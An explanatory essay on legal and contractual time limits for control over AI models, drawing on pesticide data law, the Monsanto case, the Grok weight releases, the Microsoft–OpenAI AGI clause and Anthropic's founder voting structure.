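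The company doesn't get a new exclusive period when it adds to the product. If it submits tests for a new use in 2038, those data are exclusive only until 2042, like the rest. Congress made an exception in 1996 for minor uses, such as spraying a crop that few farmers grow. For every three minor uses a company registers in the first seven years, it can get another year of exclusive use, up to three extra years.

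The companies can agree on a price for the data. If they can't, an arbitrator sets one, and courts can review the decision only for fraud or other misconduct. The data's owner loses its claim to payment if it refuses to take part, and the rival may lose its registration if it refuses, so neither gains much by stalling. The rival only has to offer payment before the EPA considers its application, so a dispute over the price need not keep its product off the market.

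The 1978 amendments let the EPA disclose safety data to members of the public even when the data contain trade secrets, but the agency generally has to keep manufacturing processes confidential. It also needs the owner's consent before it gives the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies. Model weights are closer to a manufacturing process than to safety data, so forcing a developer to publish them would go well beyond anything in this law.

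Ten years is also no guide to the right term for AI. The trial court in Monsanto's case found that a pesticide could take 14 to 22 years to develop, usually with no return until the end, and that the average company tested 20,000 chemicals for each one it sold. An industry with such long waits and poor odds needs a long time to recover its investment.

### What Monsanto could have expected

Monsanto sued, arguing that the rules took its property without the "just compensation" that the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires. The trial court agreed and blocked the rules, objecting that rivals got "a free ride at Monsanto's expense". In 1984 the Supreme Court sided mostly with the government.

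The Court first accepted that trade secrets are property. State law creates the right, and the owner can sell it or put it in a trust. But the right is valuable because it keeps others out, so the owner loses the right once others know the secret or may use it. The EPA had argued that a federal law could override Missouri's law on trade secrets. The Court rejected this argument because the Fifth Amendment would mean nothing if Congress could avoid paying for property by declaring that it was no longer property.

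Whether the government had *taken* the property depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. The law had changed twice, so the answer depended on the date of submission.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised at the time | Would later use or disclosure by the EPA be a taking? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about keeping safety data confidential | No |
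| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Confidentiality and exclusive use for trade secrets | Yes, if it broke that promise and arbitration did not make up the loss |
| From October 1, 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use, then sharing | No |

Monsanto could read in the statute what would happen to its newest data, and it chose to submit the data anyway in exchange for permission to sell its products. The Court held that such an exchange is not a taking as long as the company knows the conditions and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. The Court added that Monsanto had kept expanding its research after 1978, which suggested that the company found the exchange worthwhile.

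The ruling on the oldest data was harsher, since the law had said nothing either way about disclosure. The Court reasoned that pesticides had long been a matter of public concern and regulation, so Monsanto should have seen that the government might one day disclose the tests. Justice O'Connor disagreed and would have treated public disclosure of the oldest data as a taking too.

Monsanto also objected that the law took its property for the benefit of other companies. The Court answered that Congress could reasonably want to avoid duplicate research and get new products to consumers sooner, even if rivals gained the most. Where the government did take property, Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards but could not stop the EPA from using the data. A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agric. Prods. Co.* (1985) upheld the arbitration system against an objection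 that it left too little to the courts.

### The price of a late announcement

How much a government owes for ending a developer's exclusive control of a model can depend on when it announces the end date. Suppose a model will earn $30 billion a year for four more years. At a 10% discount rate, exclusive control is worth about $99 billion, and a government that ended it tomorrow might owe the developer roughly that much. If the government had announced the date before the developer started training, it might owe nothing. Investors would still bear a cost, but they could decide whether to invest on those terms.

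The government would owe even more compensation if it took part of the company. *Wind of change*, an article in the newsletter Better Than Random, estimates that a 2026 bill to move half the shares of three AI companies into a public fund would require over $1 trillion in compensation.

No statute promises AI developers that their weights will stay secret, and Monsanto had no such promise for its data before 1972. But Monsanto had already given that data to the government, whereas the developers have kept their weights to themselves. A law that made them hand over existing weights would therefore probably be much easier to challenge than the disclosure of Monsanto's early data.

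Advance notice alone may also not be enough. Monsanto got permission to sell a hazardous product in return for its data. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government relied on the Monsanto decision to defend a programme that made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government, sometimes for nothing. The Supreme Court replied that raisins are a healthy snack, not a dangerous pesticide, and that selling them is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property.

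AI models could fall on either side of that line. A duty to share safety tests of a model that can break into computer networks looks like the pesticide case. A duty to hand over weights so that rivals can compete looks more like the raisin case, even if the developer knew about the duty before training began.

A legislature would have a stronger legal position if it made the time limit a condition of getting something that developers want and that the government may lawfully refuse. But some developers might manage without that benefit, as the Liverpool electricity company managed without permission to dig up the streets.

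### The release controls of 2026

In 2026, the US government began to intervene in the release of some frontier models, so it may now be able to offer developers permission to release them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, requires national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the agencies must also design a framework through which developers can volunteer unreleased models for assessment.

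The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But ten days later, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies, apparently at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as an involuntary licensing system in all but name.

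A real licence would supply the starting date that trade secrets lack. Congress could, for example, require a developer to let others use a powerful model at a regulated price, starting three years after the developer gets permission to sell it.

The 2026 controls are too informal to include a condition like that. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, is suing for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Conner notes that it is also unclear which models the framework covers. Monsanto lost its claim to the newest data because the conditions were in a public statute, but investors can't take account of conditions that officials don't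 publish.

The government would also need clear authority to refuse permission. Under a truly voluntary system, a developer can reject the condition and release the model anyway. If officials can block the release, they need a legal basis, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary procedures. Congress could supply both the authority and the published conditions by passing a law.

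Even then, a term that starts at release would never begin for a model that a developer kept for its own use. A pesticide is worth little to a chemical company that never sells it, but an AI company could use an unreleased model to do research and build the next one.

### Software that opens on a date

Companies can also set a date for themselves. The Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced in 2016, lets a company publish its source code straight away without giving up control of its commercial use. Under the current version, anyone may read and modify the code, but running it in a live product requires the company's permission, which can be granted in advance for some uses. Each release has a "change date". On that date, or four years after publication if that comes sooner, the release comes under an open-source licence that the company chose at the start.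 HashiCorp, a cloud-software company, adopted the Business Source License for its widely used program Terraform in 2023, so the first releases under it will open in 2027.

The company doesn't have to do anything when the date arrives. Everyone with a copy of the code already has the later permission, even if the company has changed its mind or gone bankrupt. A licence that a company can revoke is much less reassuring. As Calvin and Leung recount, Facebook tried to add a term to React, its popular programming tool, that would have cancelled the licence of any user who got into patent litigation against it. It dropped the plan after developers objected.

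The Business Source License applies to each release separately. A company can put its next release under a stricter licence, and it always has a head start of up to four years with its newest code.

A developer could publish model weights on the same terms, but many people would ignore the restrictions, and the developer would have trouble catching anyone who ran the model on private machines. Developers that worry about copying or misuse will therefore want to withhold the weights until the release date, so the public has to rely on the developer to keep its promise to release them.

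xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made several promises of this kind about its Grok models.

| Model | What Musk said | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-1 | March 11, 2024: open within a week | xAI released the weights on March 17, 2024 |
| Grok 2 | February 2025: open in the coming months | xAI released the weights in August 2025 |
| Grok 3 | August 2025: open in about six months | Apparently still unreleased in early December 2026 |

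xAI kept the first promise in six days. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, records that both the code and the weights came under the permissive Apache 2 licence, in a download of 318 gigabytes that needed very powerful hardware to run.

The second release, a year after the model's launch, came with more conditions. Musk called the model Grok 2.5 and said it was the company's best of the previous year. According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, the licence allows free use for research and non-commercial projects, but commercial users have to follow xAI's guidelines, and nobody may use the model to develop or train other large AI models. This last restriction bars rivals from using the weights in the way that would most threaten xAI's position.

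Musk set the third date himself. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* quotes him saying that Grok 3 "will be made open source in about 6 months", which meant around February 2026. That month, someone asked him on X whether the company would open the model, and he answered "Yes". His answer only repeated the promise, though TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported that it fulfilled the pledge. In late 2026, xAI's public repositories seemed to contain weights for only the first two models. By then Grok 3 was more than 21 months old, and several newer versions had replaced it.

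Nobody outside the company could do much about the delay, because a promise posted on social media doesn't give the public a right to the weights. A developer that wanted people to believe its promise could sign a contract and deposit the weights with an independent party, with instructions to release them on the promised date.

### What an old model is worth

Model weights lose value so quickly that the public may get very little when a time limit arrives. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the lowest price for a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or about two-thirds every year. Mozilla also uses data on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. For the leading closed models, this length has been doubling every five and a half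 months.

If both trends continued, a developer and the public would be in roughly the following position when a model's term ended.

| Length of the term | Price of the same ability, compared with launch | Share of the model's value still to come | How many times longer a task the newest model could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 58% | 55% | 2 |
| 1 year | 34% | 30% | 5 |
| 2 years | 11% | 9% | 21 |
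| 4 years | 1.3% | 0.9% | 420 |

The third column assumes that sales stay constant, so revenue falls in line with the price, and it discounts future income at 10% a year. It probably understates what the developer would lose, because people use more AI when it gets cheaper. The trends could also slow. In August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first increase in the list price of an open model.

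Still, the table shows that a four-year term would cost the developer almost nothing because the public would get hardly anything of value. A six-month term would give the public something valuable but take away more than half of the developer's expected earnings, and many models would no longer repay their cost. One or two years looks like the most plausible compromise for weights. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models already match the leading closed models after about four months, so even a one-year term would add little as long as developers keep publishing open-weight models.

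For people who only use AI, an old model may be good enough. In Mozilla's comparison of the best open and closed models, both could handle tasks of under eight hours, which covers a lot of ordinary work. A hospital that has built its records system around one model cares that the developer might withdraw it or triple the price, but may not care that a newer model can do tasks 20 times as long. A guaranteed right to keep using an old model would protect these customers from some of the harm of dependence.

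A rival that received two-year-old weights would still lack the newest training methods and the computing capacity to catch up, much as free telephone patents did little for manufacturers who had nobody to sell to. Running the weights also takes work. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and developers' most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure or computing. A time limit on each model's weights would therefore do little to reduce the leader's power, and preventing lock-in would require other limits as well.

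### Access without the weights

Nobody can take back published weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, warns that developers lose control at that point, and the government may not be able to step in. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government little room to regulate open-weight models. If a model turned out to be dangerous a year after its term ended, it would be too late to undo the release.

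Delaying the release of model weights removes some of the danger. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse, starting with a small version in February 2019 and publishing the full model that November. This gave it nine months to see what people did with the smaller versions. A longer delay also gives software companies time to fix the flaws that a model can find. But some knowledge stays dangerous, and if a model can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, the explanation will work just as well in four years.

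The risk of publishing an old closed model also depends on what is already public. While open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, publishing the old model adds little danger and little access. If developers stopped releasing new open-weight models, an old frontier model would be much more valuable to the public, but it would also give criminals something they couldn't get elsewhere.

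Under pesticide law, the EPA consults a company's data on behalf of rivals who never have to see it, which suggests a way to share the benefit of a secret without sharing the secret. After a set period, the law could require an AI developer to run its old model for anyone who met basic safety rules, and an arbitrator would set the price if the two sides couldn't agree. The weights would stay on secure servers, and anyone who used the model to plan a cyberattack would lose access. The developer couldn't cut them off if they had their own copy. An outside body would have to review these decisions, because the developer could otherwise shut out rivals by calling them security risks.

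This would probably be easier to defend in court than forced publication. O'Connor thought it important to distinguish public disclosure of a trade secret from its use inside the EPA. The majority treated both as possible takings of the data from 1972 to 1978, so a developer might still have a claim if the law changed after it had trained the model, but it would lose less than if its weights were published. A developer might also argue that a duty to publish weights is compelled speech, but that would be harder to argue about a duty to serve customers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections in case they are.

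Setting the price would be difficult. In Monsanto's case, the trial court complained that the statute gave arbitrators no guidance on what just compensation should include. *Determining Compensation*, a law review article from the 1980s, cites a report of "sharply divergent opinions" at a 1985 industry meeting on the question. One method is to have a rival pay half of what the first company spent. If a model cost $100 billion, the rival would owe $50 billion for access to something that may have lost most of its value. It would make more sense to charge customers the cost of running the old model plus a modest return, and let the developer recover its investment during the exclusive period.

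The developer would also remain in charge of the service. It might run the old model slowly, or want to shut it down because it could earn more by using the same chips to run a new one. The law could require the developer to deposit a copy of the weights with an independent host, which would take over if the service stopped or became much worse. But every extra copy gives thieves another target, so the host would need security at least as good as the developer's, and somebody would have to pay for it.

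## Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology: an expiry tied to AGI

xAI only promised to release its models by certain dates, but OpenAI wrote an end condition into a contract with its largest investor. In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and got commercial rights to its technology. As OpenAI (2019) announced at the time, it would license only "pre-AGI technologies", meaning what it built before artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived, and Microsoft would have no right to systems from then on.

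Under this "AGI clause", Microsoft would lose the rights it had paid for just as AGI made them most valuable. OpenAI presented this as a benefit to the public. It wrote on its website, which VentureBeat quoted in November 2023, that Microsoft had agreed to "leave AGI technologies and governance for the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity".

Microsoft gave up little by agreeing to the clause. In 2019 its executives had few reservations about it because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. Suppose a licence earns the same amount every year for five years, and investors discount future income at 10%. If AGI has a 1% chance of arriving each year, the clause lowers the licence's value by about 2%. If the chance is 20%, the value falls by more than a third, and by more still if AGI would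 have raised the licence's earnings. An investor will therefore accept such a clause in return for little while the triggering event seems remote, then try to remove it as the event gets closer.

### The changing definition of AGI

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from there. The 2019 contract used almost the same definition, but that year's announcement described a more capable system, one that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. A system that did most office jobs better than people might meet the contract's definition but fall far short of the announcement's description.

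In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on a very different test. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI's revenue in 2023 was $2 billion. Willison cites a December 2024 report of the agreement by The Information, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

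The profit test resembles the moral argument that control can end once investors have been rewarded. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion from its investments in OpenAI. Microsoft would have kept its licence until OpenAI could pay its early investors about as much as Microsoft alone hoped to receive. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that the investments had worked out well "because we took the risk".

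Profit is a poor measure of AGI, though. A company might earn $100 billion from a popular but unremarkable product, or build an extraordinary system and earn little because rivals sell something similar. The reported wording also concerned what the systems were *able* to earn, so someone would still have had to forecast their profits.

On October 28, 2025, the companies replaced these terms. Under the new terms, described by OpenAI (2025), an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and some of Microsoft's rights would continue even if it did. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed. On April 27, 2026, they announced another set of terms.

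| Microsoft's right | October 2025 | April 27, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Until AGI | Ended |
| Use of confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

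The October terms had already removed the most important part of the time limit, because Microsoft would get OpenAI's models after AGI too. Its access to research, which included models that OpenAI meant only for internal use, could still end early. In April, OpenAI (2026) said that the revenue payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, as does Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. The announcement doesn't mention research, so the AGI condition could conceivably still apply to research access.

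### Who decides that AGI has arrived

OpenAI stood to gain a lot from declaring AGI. Under the original terms, a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models. Under the October 2025 terms, a verified declaration would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which were about 20% of revenue, or more than $4 billion on 2025 sales. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The technology writer M. G. Siegler calls the power of OpenAI's board to declare AGI a "huge conflict of interest", though he adds that the board had to consult Microsoft.

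The board had a duty to the nonprofit's mission, and most of its members were supposed to have no stake in the company. Anthony Casey, a law professor, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so specific, but that he saw no legal obstacle.

Within days of that interview, the board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and most of the directors soon lost their seats. Microsoft had no seat, but court documents that GeekWire examined show Nadella and his chief technology officer exchanging messages with Altman about who should join the new board, and turning some candidates down. They were trying to rescue OpenAI, not to influence a ruling on AGI, but Microsoft still helped to choose the directors whose ruling could end its licence.

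The October 2025 panel was an improvement, since neither company could settle the question alone. However, it would only verify a declaration that OpenAI had already made. It protected Microsoft if OpenAI declared AGI too early, but as announced, it couldn't act if OpenAI reached AGI and said nothing. The companies didn't say who would sit on the panel or who would appoint them. They also didn't publish a definition of AGI for the panel to apply, and experts can't verify that a system is AGI without one.

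The Charter's definition would not have helped the panel much. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a commentary from early 2026, asks which people a system has to outperform, and whether anyone can tell before companies start using it. The heads of the two companies also disagreed. Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that it hadn't changed the world much, which would mean the trigger event had already happened. Nadella wanted to see the world economy growing by 10% a year, which might be decades away. Altman's remark had no effect on the contract, and Microsoft's licence was still exclusive the following February.

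Reuters suggests learning from catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster strikes. After vague terms led to long lawsuits, issuers moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Companies that buy experimental drugs similarly promise extra payments if the US regulator approves the drug by a certain date.

These examples are hard to copy for AI. An AI developer can train a model to do well on a test, or hold back a model that would pass, whereas an insurer cannot change the wind. A regulator approves drugs under public rules, but no comparable body certifies AGI. The $100 billion test illustrates a second problem, which is that a number people can check may have little to do with the event they care about. Some triggers, such as a founder leaving the company, avoid both problems.

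A workable capability trigger would probably need several tests, which an outside body chooses and keeps secret until it runs them. That body would need access to unreleased models and the power to start an assessment itself. It would also have to update the tests as models improve, and the two sides could dispute each update.

### Why the companies gave it up

Investors dislike a contract that could change drastically on a date nobody can predict. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032* reports that many on Wall Street had seen the OpenAI relationship as a serious uncertainty, and that Microsoft's shares rose by as much as 4.2% when the companies announced the October 2025 terms. The rise was a response to the whole deal, which changed the AGI clause but also gave Microsoft a 27% stake in OpenAI and committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's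 cloud services.

OpenAI also wanted certainty, partly because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) describes the April amendment as friendly to a stock-market listing. The clause had been acceptable in 2019 because AGI seemed so far away, but a few weeks before the amendment Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop at AGI, because AGI was now a "near-term thing".

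Microsoft also had a strong bargaining position. Under the terms of its first investment, "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure, needed the consent of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. In 2025, OpenAI wanted to turn its profit-making arm into a more conventional company, and a large investment led by SoftBank depended on completing this by the end of the year. GeekWire's documents show that OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for the change. Microsoft gave it in a deal that also extended its licence past AGI.

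An expiry clause is therefore weak if the party that would lose the right controls something else the other party will need. OpenAI might have kept the clause if Microsoft had been unable to block OpenAI's restructuring.

Another weakness of the clause was that the two companies could change it whenever they both wanted to. The "rest of humanity", for whom OpenAI said it was reserving AGI, was not a party to the contract and couldn't object. People outside the companies learned about the profit test only from a news report, the year after the companies agreed to it. The full 36-page contract from 2019 came out only through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Jury selection in that case began on the day the companies announced they were dropping the AGI condition.

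Public officials had some influence on the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the company completed it after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. But the April 2026 announcement presents the end of the AGI condition as a matter between the two companies and doesn't mention any public body.

Legislatures change their minds as well. The British Parliament doubled the electricity companies' term after six years, under pressure from the industry. But the government had to defend the change in open debate, and members could vote against it. A private contract could partly imitate this by requiring the parties to publish any amendment several months before it takes effect, or to get the consent of an independent trustee. OpenAI's nonprofit was supposed to be something like that trustee, but it also controlled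 a company that needed Microsoft's approval and money.

### The case for a fixed date

The April 2026 amendment looks better if the AGI clause was never going to work. The end of 2032 is an unambiguous date. The two companies no longer need to agree on what AGI means to know when the payments end, and OpenAI can't escape those payments by exaggerating what its models can do, though it may still have a reason to exaggerate to other investors. Reuters mentions a report that a large contribution from Amazon could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI.

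The amendment also ended Microsoft's exclusive rights at once, so OpenAI can now sell all its products through Amazon, Google or any other cloud provider. The rights would otherwise have lasted until AGI, which on Nadella's view could have been a very long time. Foley points out that OpenAI already had deals with both Amazon and Google, so Microsoft was partly agreeing to what was already happening. An analyst she quotes thinks the change should reassure regulators who had worried about Microsoft locking in customers. Customers of other cloud providers will find OpenAI's models easier to get, though OpenAI still decides what to sell them and on what terms.

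The new cap on payments limits Microsoft's reward as well. The companies haven't disclosed the cap, but PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts it at $38 billion. At 20% of revenue, the payments would reach the cap after $190 billion of sales, which PitchBook expects around 2028.

Microsoft and OpenAI can still change a fixed expiry date if both agree. Before October 2025, Microsoft's access was due to run through 2030 unless AGI came first. The companies then moved that date to 2032.

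### What the clause left alone

Even at its strongest, the clause limited Microsoft's rights, not OpenAI's control. According to Fortune (2019), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". If the board had declared AGI, OpenAI could have kept the system private, sold it at any price or licensed it to another company. Nobody else would have gained a right to use it.

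The clause could have concentrated more power in one company. Under the original terms, OpenAI alone would have had rights to the models after AGI, when its technology mattered most. A licence that continues after AGI gives Microsoft rights to them too. Microsoft does not represent the public, but its right to offer the same models gives customers an alternative if OpenAI cuts them off.

The argument for the original clause depends on trusting OpenAI's nonprofit to use AGI for everyone's benefit once it was free of investors' claims. OpenAI says the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company, though GeekWire notes that it has become a minority shareholder. The clause gave the nonprofit more freedom to act without giving anyone outside OpenAI a right to the technology or a say in its use.

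## Founders' voting control of AI companies

The AGI clause did not affect who ran OpenAI. Who runs a company depends on who can elect its directors. Founders who sell most of their company often keep this power by holding founder shares, which carry extra votes. A company with such shares is called dual-class, because the founders' shares are in one class and the public's in another.

A founder share typically has ten votes and a public share has one. Suppose the founders own 10 of a company's 100 shares. They have 100 votes to the public's 90, so they win any ordinary vote. Founder shares usually become one-vote shares when sold, so if the founders sell five, they have 50 votes to the public's 95. They lose their majority once they own less than one share in eleven.

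Founders whose shares carry extra votes could stay in control for life if they never sell, so some companies add a sunset clause that ends those votes. Some clauses take effect a fixed number of years after the company first sells shares to the public. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders in the US, wants one vote per share from the start but accepts unequal votes if they end within seven years. In 2018 it asked the two main American stock exchanges to require that limit for newly listed companies. Other clauses take effect when the founder dies, leaves or sells most of their shares, all of which are far easier to verify than the arrival of AGI.

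### One share with 50.1% of the vote

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Until then, its leaders had no extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Going public gave them a voting majority through an unusual design, described on the cover of the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

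| Class of share | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Founders, the public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| F (a single share) | The Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
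| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote covers most of what shareholders decide, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The seven founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president. A majority of the founders directs the Class F share, so any four can decide its vote (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

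According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes if there is no majority among the founders. If four founders remained and they split two against two, the Class A shareholders would therefore decide.

Ordinary founder shares lose their voting majority if the founders sell enough of them or the company issues enough new shares to other people, but the Class F share keeps its 50.1% majority in both cases. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that issuing more Class A shares leaves the 50.1% unchanged.

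Lichtenberg reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. Together the founders therefore own roughly 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and their stake will fall to 2% if they do so. With ten votes a share, that 2% would carry about 17% of the vote, but with the Class F share the founders would keep 50.1%.

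A founder who sells too many shares can lose their place in the Founder LLC, but the limit is loose. According to Lichtenberg, a founder who gives away 98% of their shares still has a say. Three founders who each kept only 2% of their shares would together own less than 0.1% of Anthropic but could still direct a majority of the vote.

### How long the founders could stay in control

The Class F share has no fixed term. Lichtenberg says it goes away once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so five would have to leave. A founder can leave by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story published by Ya Libnan.

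If each founder is equally likely to leave in any year, whatever the others do, then by a rough estimate the founders' control would last slightly longer on average than a typical founder stays at the company.

| Average time a founder stays | Average length of founder control | Chance that it lasts 7 years | Chance that it lasts 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 11 years | 77% | 6% |
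| 20 years | 22 years | 97% | 51% |
| 30 years | 33 years | 99% | 79% |

In all three cases, founder control would probably last longer than the investors' seven-year standard. If the founders tend to stay about 20 years, it has an even chance of outlasting a patent filed on the day the company goes public. The assumption that the founders leave independently of one another is doubtful, though. The group left OpenAI together in 2020, and a serious quarrel or scandal could make several of them leave at once. They could also all stay for decades because they like working together.

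A September Reuters story, based on an early copy of the filing, said that the extra votes start to lapse when two or fewer "co-founders or their successors" remain. Lichtenberg, writing about the October filing, mentions only founders. If successors count and the remaining founders can appoint them, the group could replace each person who left, and its control might never end. If only the original seven count, the extra votes end no more than 90 days after the number of remaining founders falls to two.

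### Who gains when the Class F share lapses

Once the Class F share is gone, the Class A shareholders hold the entire general vote and can elect three of the seven directors. The trust still elects the other four, so even someone who bought every Class A share on the stock market would not control a majority of the board. Business partners such as Amazon and Google would have no votes from their Class N shares, which generally become Class A shares only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.

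Shareholders could replace even the three directors they elect only slowly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters story, reports that after the lapse the board will divide into three groups of similar size, and directors will serve three-year terms. If each group included one of the shareholders' seats, shareholders would need three annual elections to replace all three directors. Companies once favoured this arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers, but most large US companies now elect all their directors every year.

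Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, but that the trust will run it once enough of them leave. On his reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. After the lapse, the trust would therefore elect the same four directors but have more power, because the founders could no longer help to overrule it.

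Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose directors in stages. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust could at first choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the milestones as based on time and funding. By October 2026 the trust could fill four of seven seats, although it had left one of the four empty. Few AI companies have promised to hand over part of their control in stages and then done so. Anthropic made the promise while it was still small and private, and the trust that would receive the control already existed.

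The flotation also means the founders can choose a director whom investors used to choose. Before it, common shareholders elected two directors, the Amodeis, and investors with preferred shares elected a third (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Class F and Class A shareholders now elect all three.

The trust's own power has no expiry date. Its trustees serve one-year terms, but they elect their successors. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks this could protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He calls choosing five people for such a task "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

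Outsiders have also struggled to tell how secure the trust is. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it under unpublished terms. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later described the charter as somewhat reassuring, because modifying the trust required a shareholder vote and the approval of at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven, six directors would have to approve, including at least three of the trust's four. But the charter is only one of the relevant documents, and in early October 2026 loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the agreement that governs the trust.

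### Control at Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and OpenAI

Meta's founder shares have ten votes each, which gave Mark Zuckerberg about 60% of the vote in 2025 although he owned less than 15% of the company. The extra votes generally disappear when he sells shares, but they have no end date. In 2016 the company proposed a rule that would have ended his extra votes if he stopped leading the company. The rule was part of a plan to issue shares without votes, which the company dropped in 2017 after shareholders sued.

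Founders can keep control of a company they no longer run unless their voting rights end when they step down. Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up their executive posts at Alphabet, which owns Google, in December 2019, but they kept a majority of the votes through their founder shares, which have no fixed term. At Anthropic, a founder who quits loses their say over the Class F share, but the group keeps control until five founders have left.

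A Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan contrasts Anthropic's seven founders with SpaceX, which owns xAI and whose recent flotation concentrated power with Elon Musk. He can use that power without any colleague's agreement. When one person holds the votes, how long control lasts depends on that person's career and on whether the votes can pass to heirs.

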